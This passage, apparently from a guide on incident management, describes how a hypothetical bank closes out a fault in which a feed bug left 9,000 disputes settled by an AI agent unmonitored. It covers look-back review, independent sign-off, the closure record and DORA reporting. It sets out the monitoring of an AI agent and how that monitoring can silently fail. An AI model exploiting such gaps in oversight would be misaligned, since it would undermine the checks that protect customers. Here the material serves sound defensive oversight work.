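However, these customers went without a safeguard that the bank had promised its board, and the bank knows who they are. A second reading and a letter are worth the effort, but spending 1,400 hours reading to find an expected total of less than one harmful action is not. The bank should also mark all 9,000 disputes in its records so that if one of these customers later complains, the complaints handler will know to read the file instead of relying on the agent's decision.

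### Sign-off and the closure record

Someone who didn't make the repair should decide whether it worked, because the engineers who made it have spent two days on the problem and want it to be over. The EU's technical standard requires the people who approve a change to be independent of those who requested it and carried it out. At Knight, nobody had to check the technician's work, and the SEC found that a written rule requiring a simple second check could have prevented the incident. At the card-dispute bank, the tester in the risk function could sign off on the repair, provided she had no part in designing it.

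Her statement should be specific enough for somebody else to check, such as "All 299 test cases received scores on Wednesday," rather than "The feed repair process is complete," which gives almost no information about whether records arrive. Five months before the loss, Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the SEC's rule, not noticing that the rule required him to certify that its controls and procedures did comply.

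The closure record should let a person who wasn't there understand the fault and challenge the decision to close it:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Timeline | Began Tuesday 9 a.m.; found the next Monday 9 a.m.; repaired Wednesday |
| Discovery | Weekly comparison of disputes settled and scored; an hourly one would have found the fault on the first day |
| Cause | Feed update dropped records above five megabytes without an alarm |
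| Extent | 9,000 disputes unmonitored |
| Decisions | Who stopped the agent, who allowed it to restart, and with what limits |
| Repair | What changed, and which other feeds the engineers checked |
| Tests | 299 of 299 random cases scored; results for large records and the parallel run |
| Look-back | 10 harmful actions confirmed; about 8 estimated to remain before further steps |
| Customers | Refunds, letters and replies |
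| Cost | Refunds, fraud losses and staff time |
| Reports | What the bank told regulators and when, or why it didn't report |
| Temporary controls | When staff removed each one |
| Sign-off | Name, date and evidence seen |

A final report under DORA would also include much of this, since it must cover the root causes, when the firm addressed them, how it resolved the incident, and the costs and losses. After a major incident that disrupts its core activities, a firm must also review how quickly staff responded to alerts and how well they escalated the problem.

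Testing should continue after the record is closed. At Metro Bank, closing the record ended testing for 17 months. The card-dispute bank should compare its lists hourly instead of weekly and add records larger than five megabytes to the daily seeded cases, because the next feed update could easily bring the old limit back.
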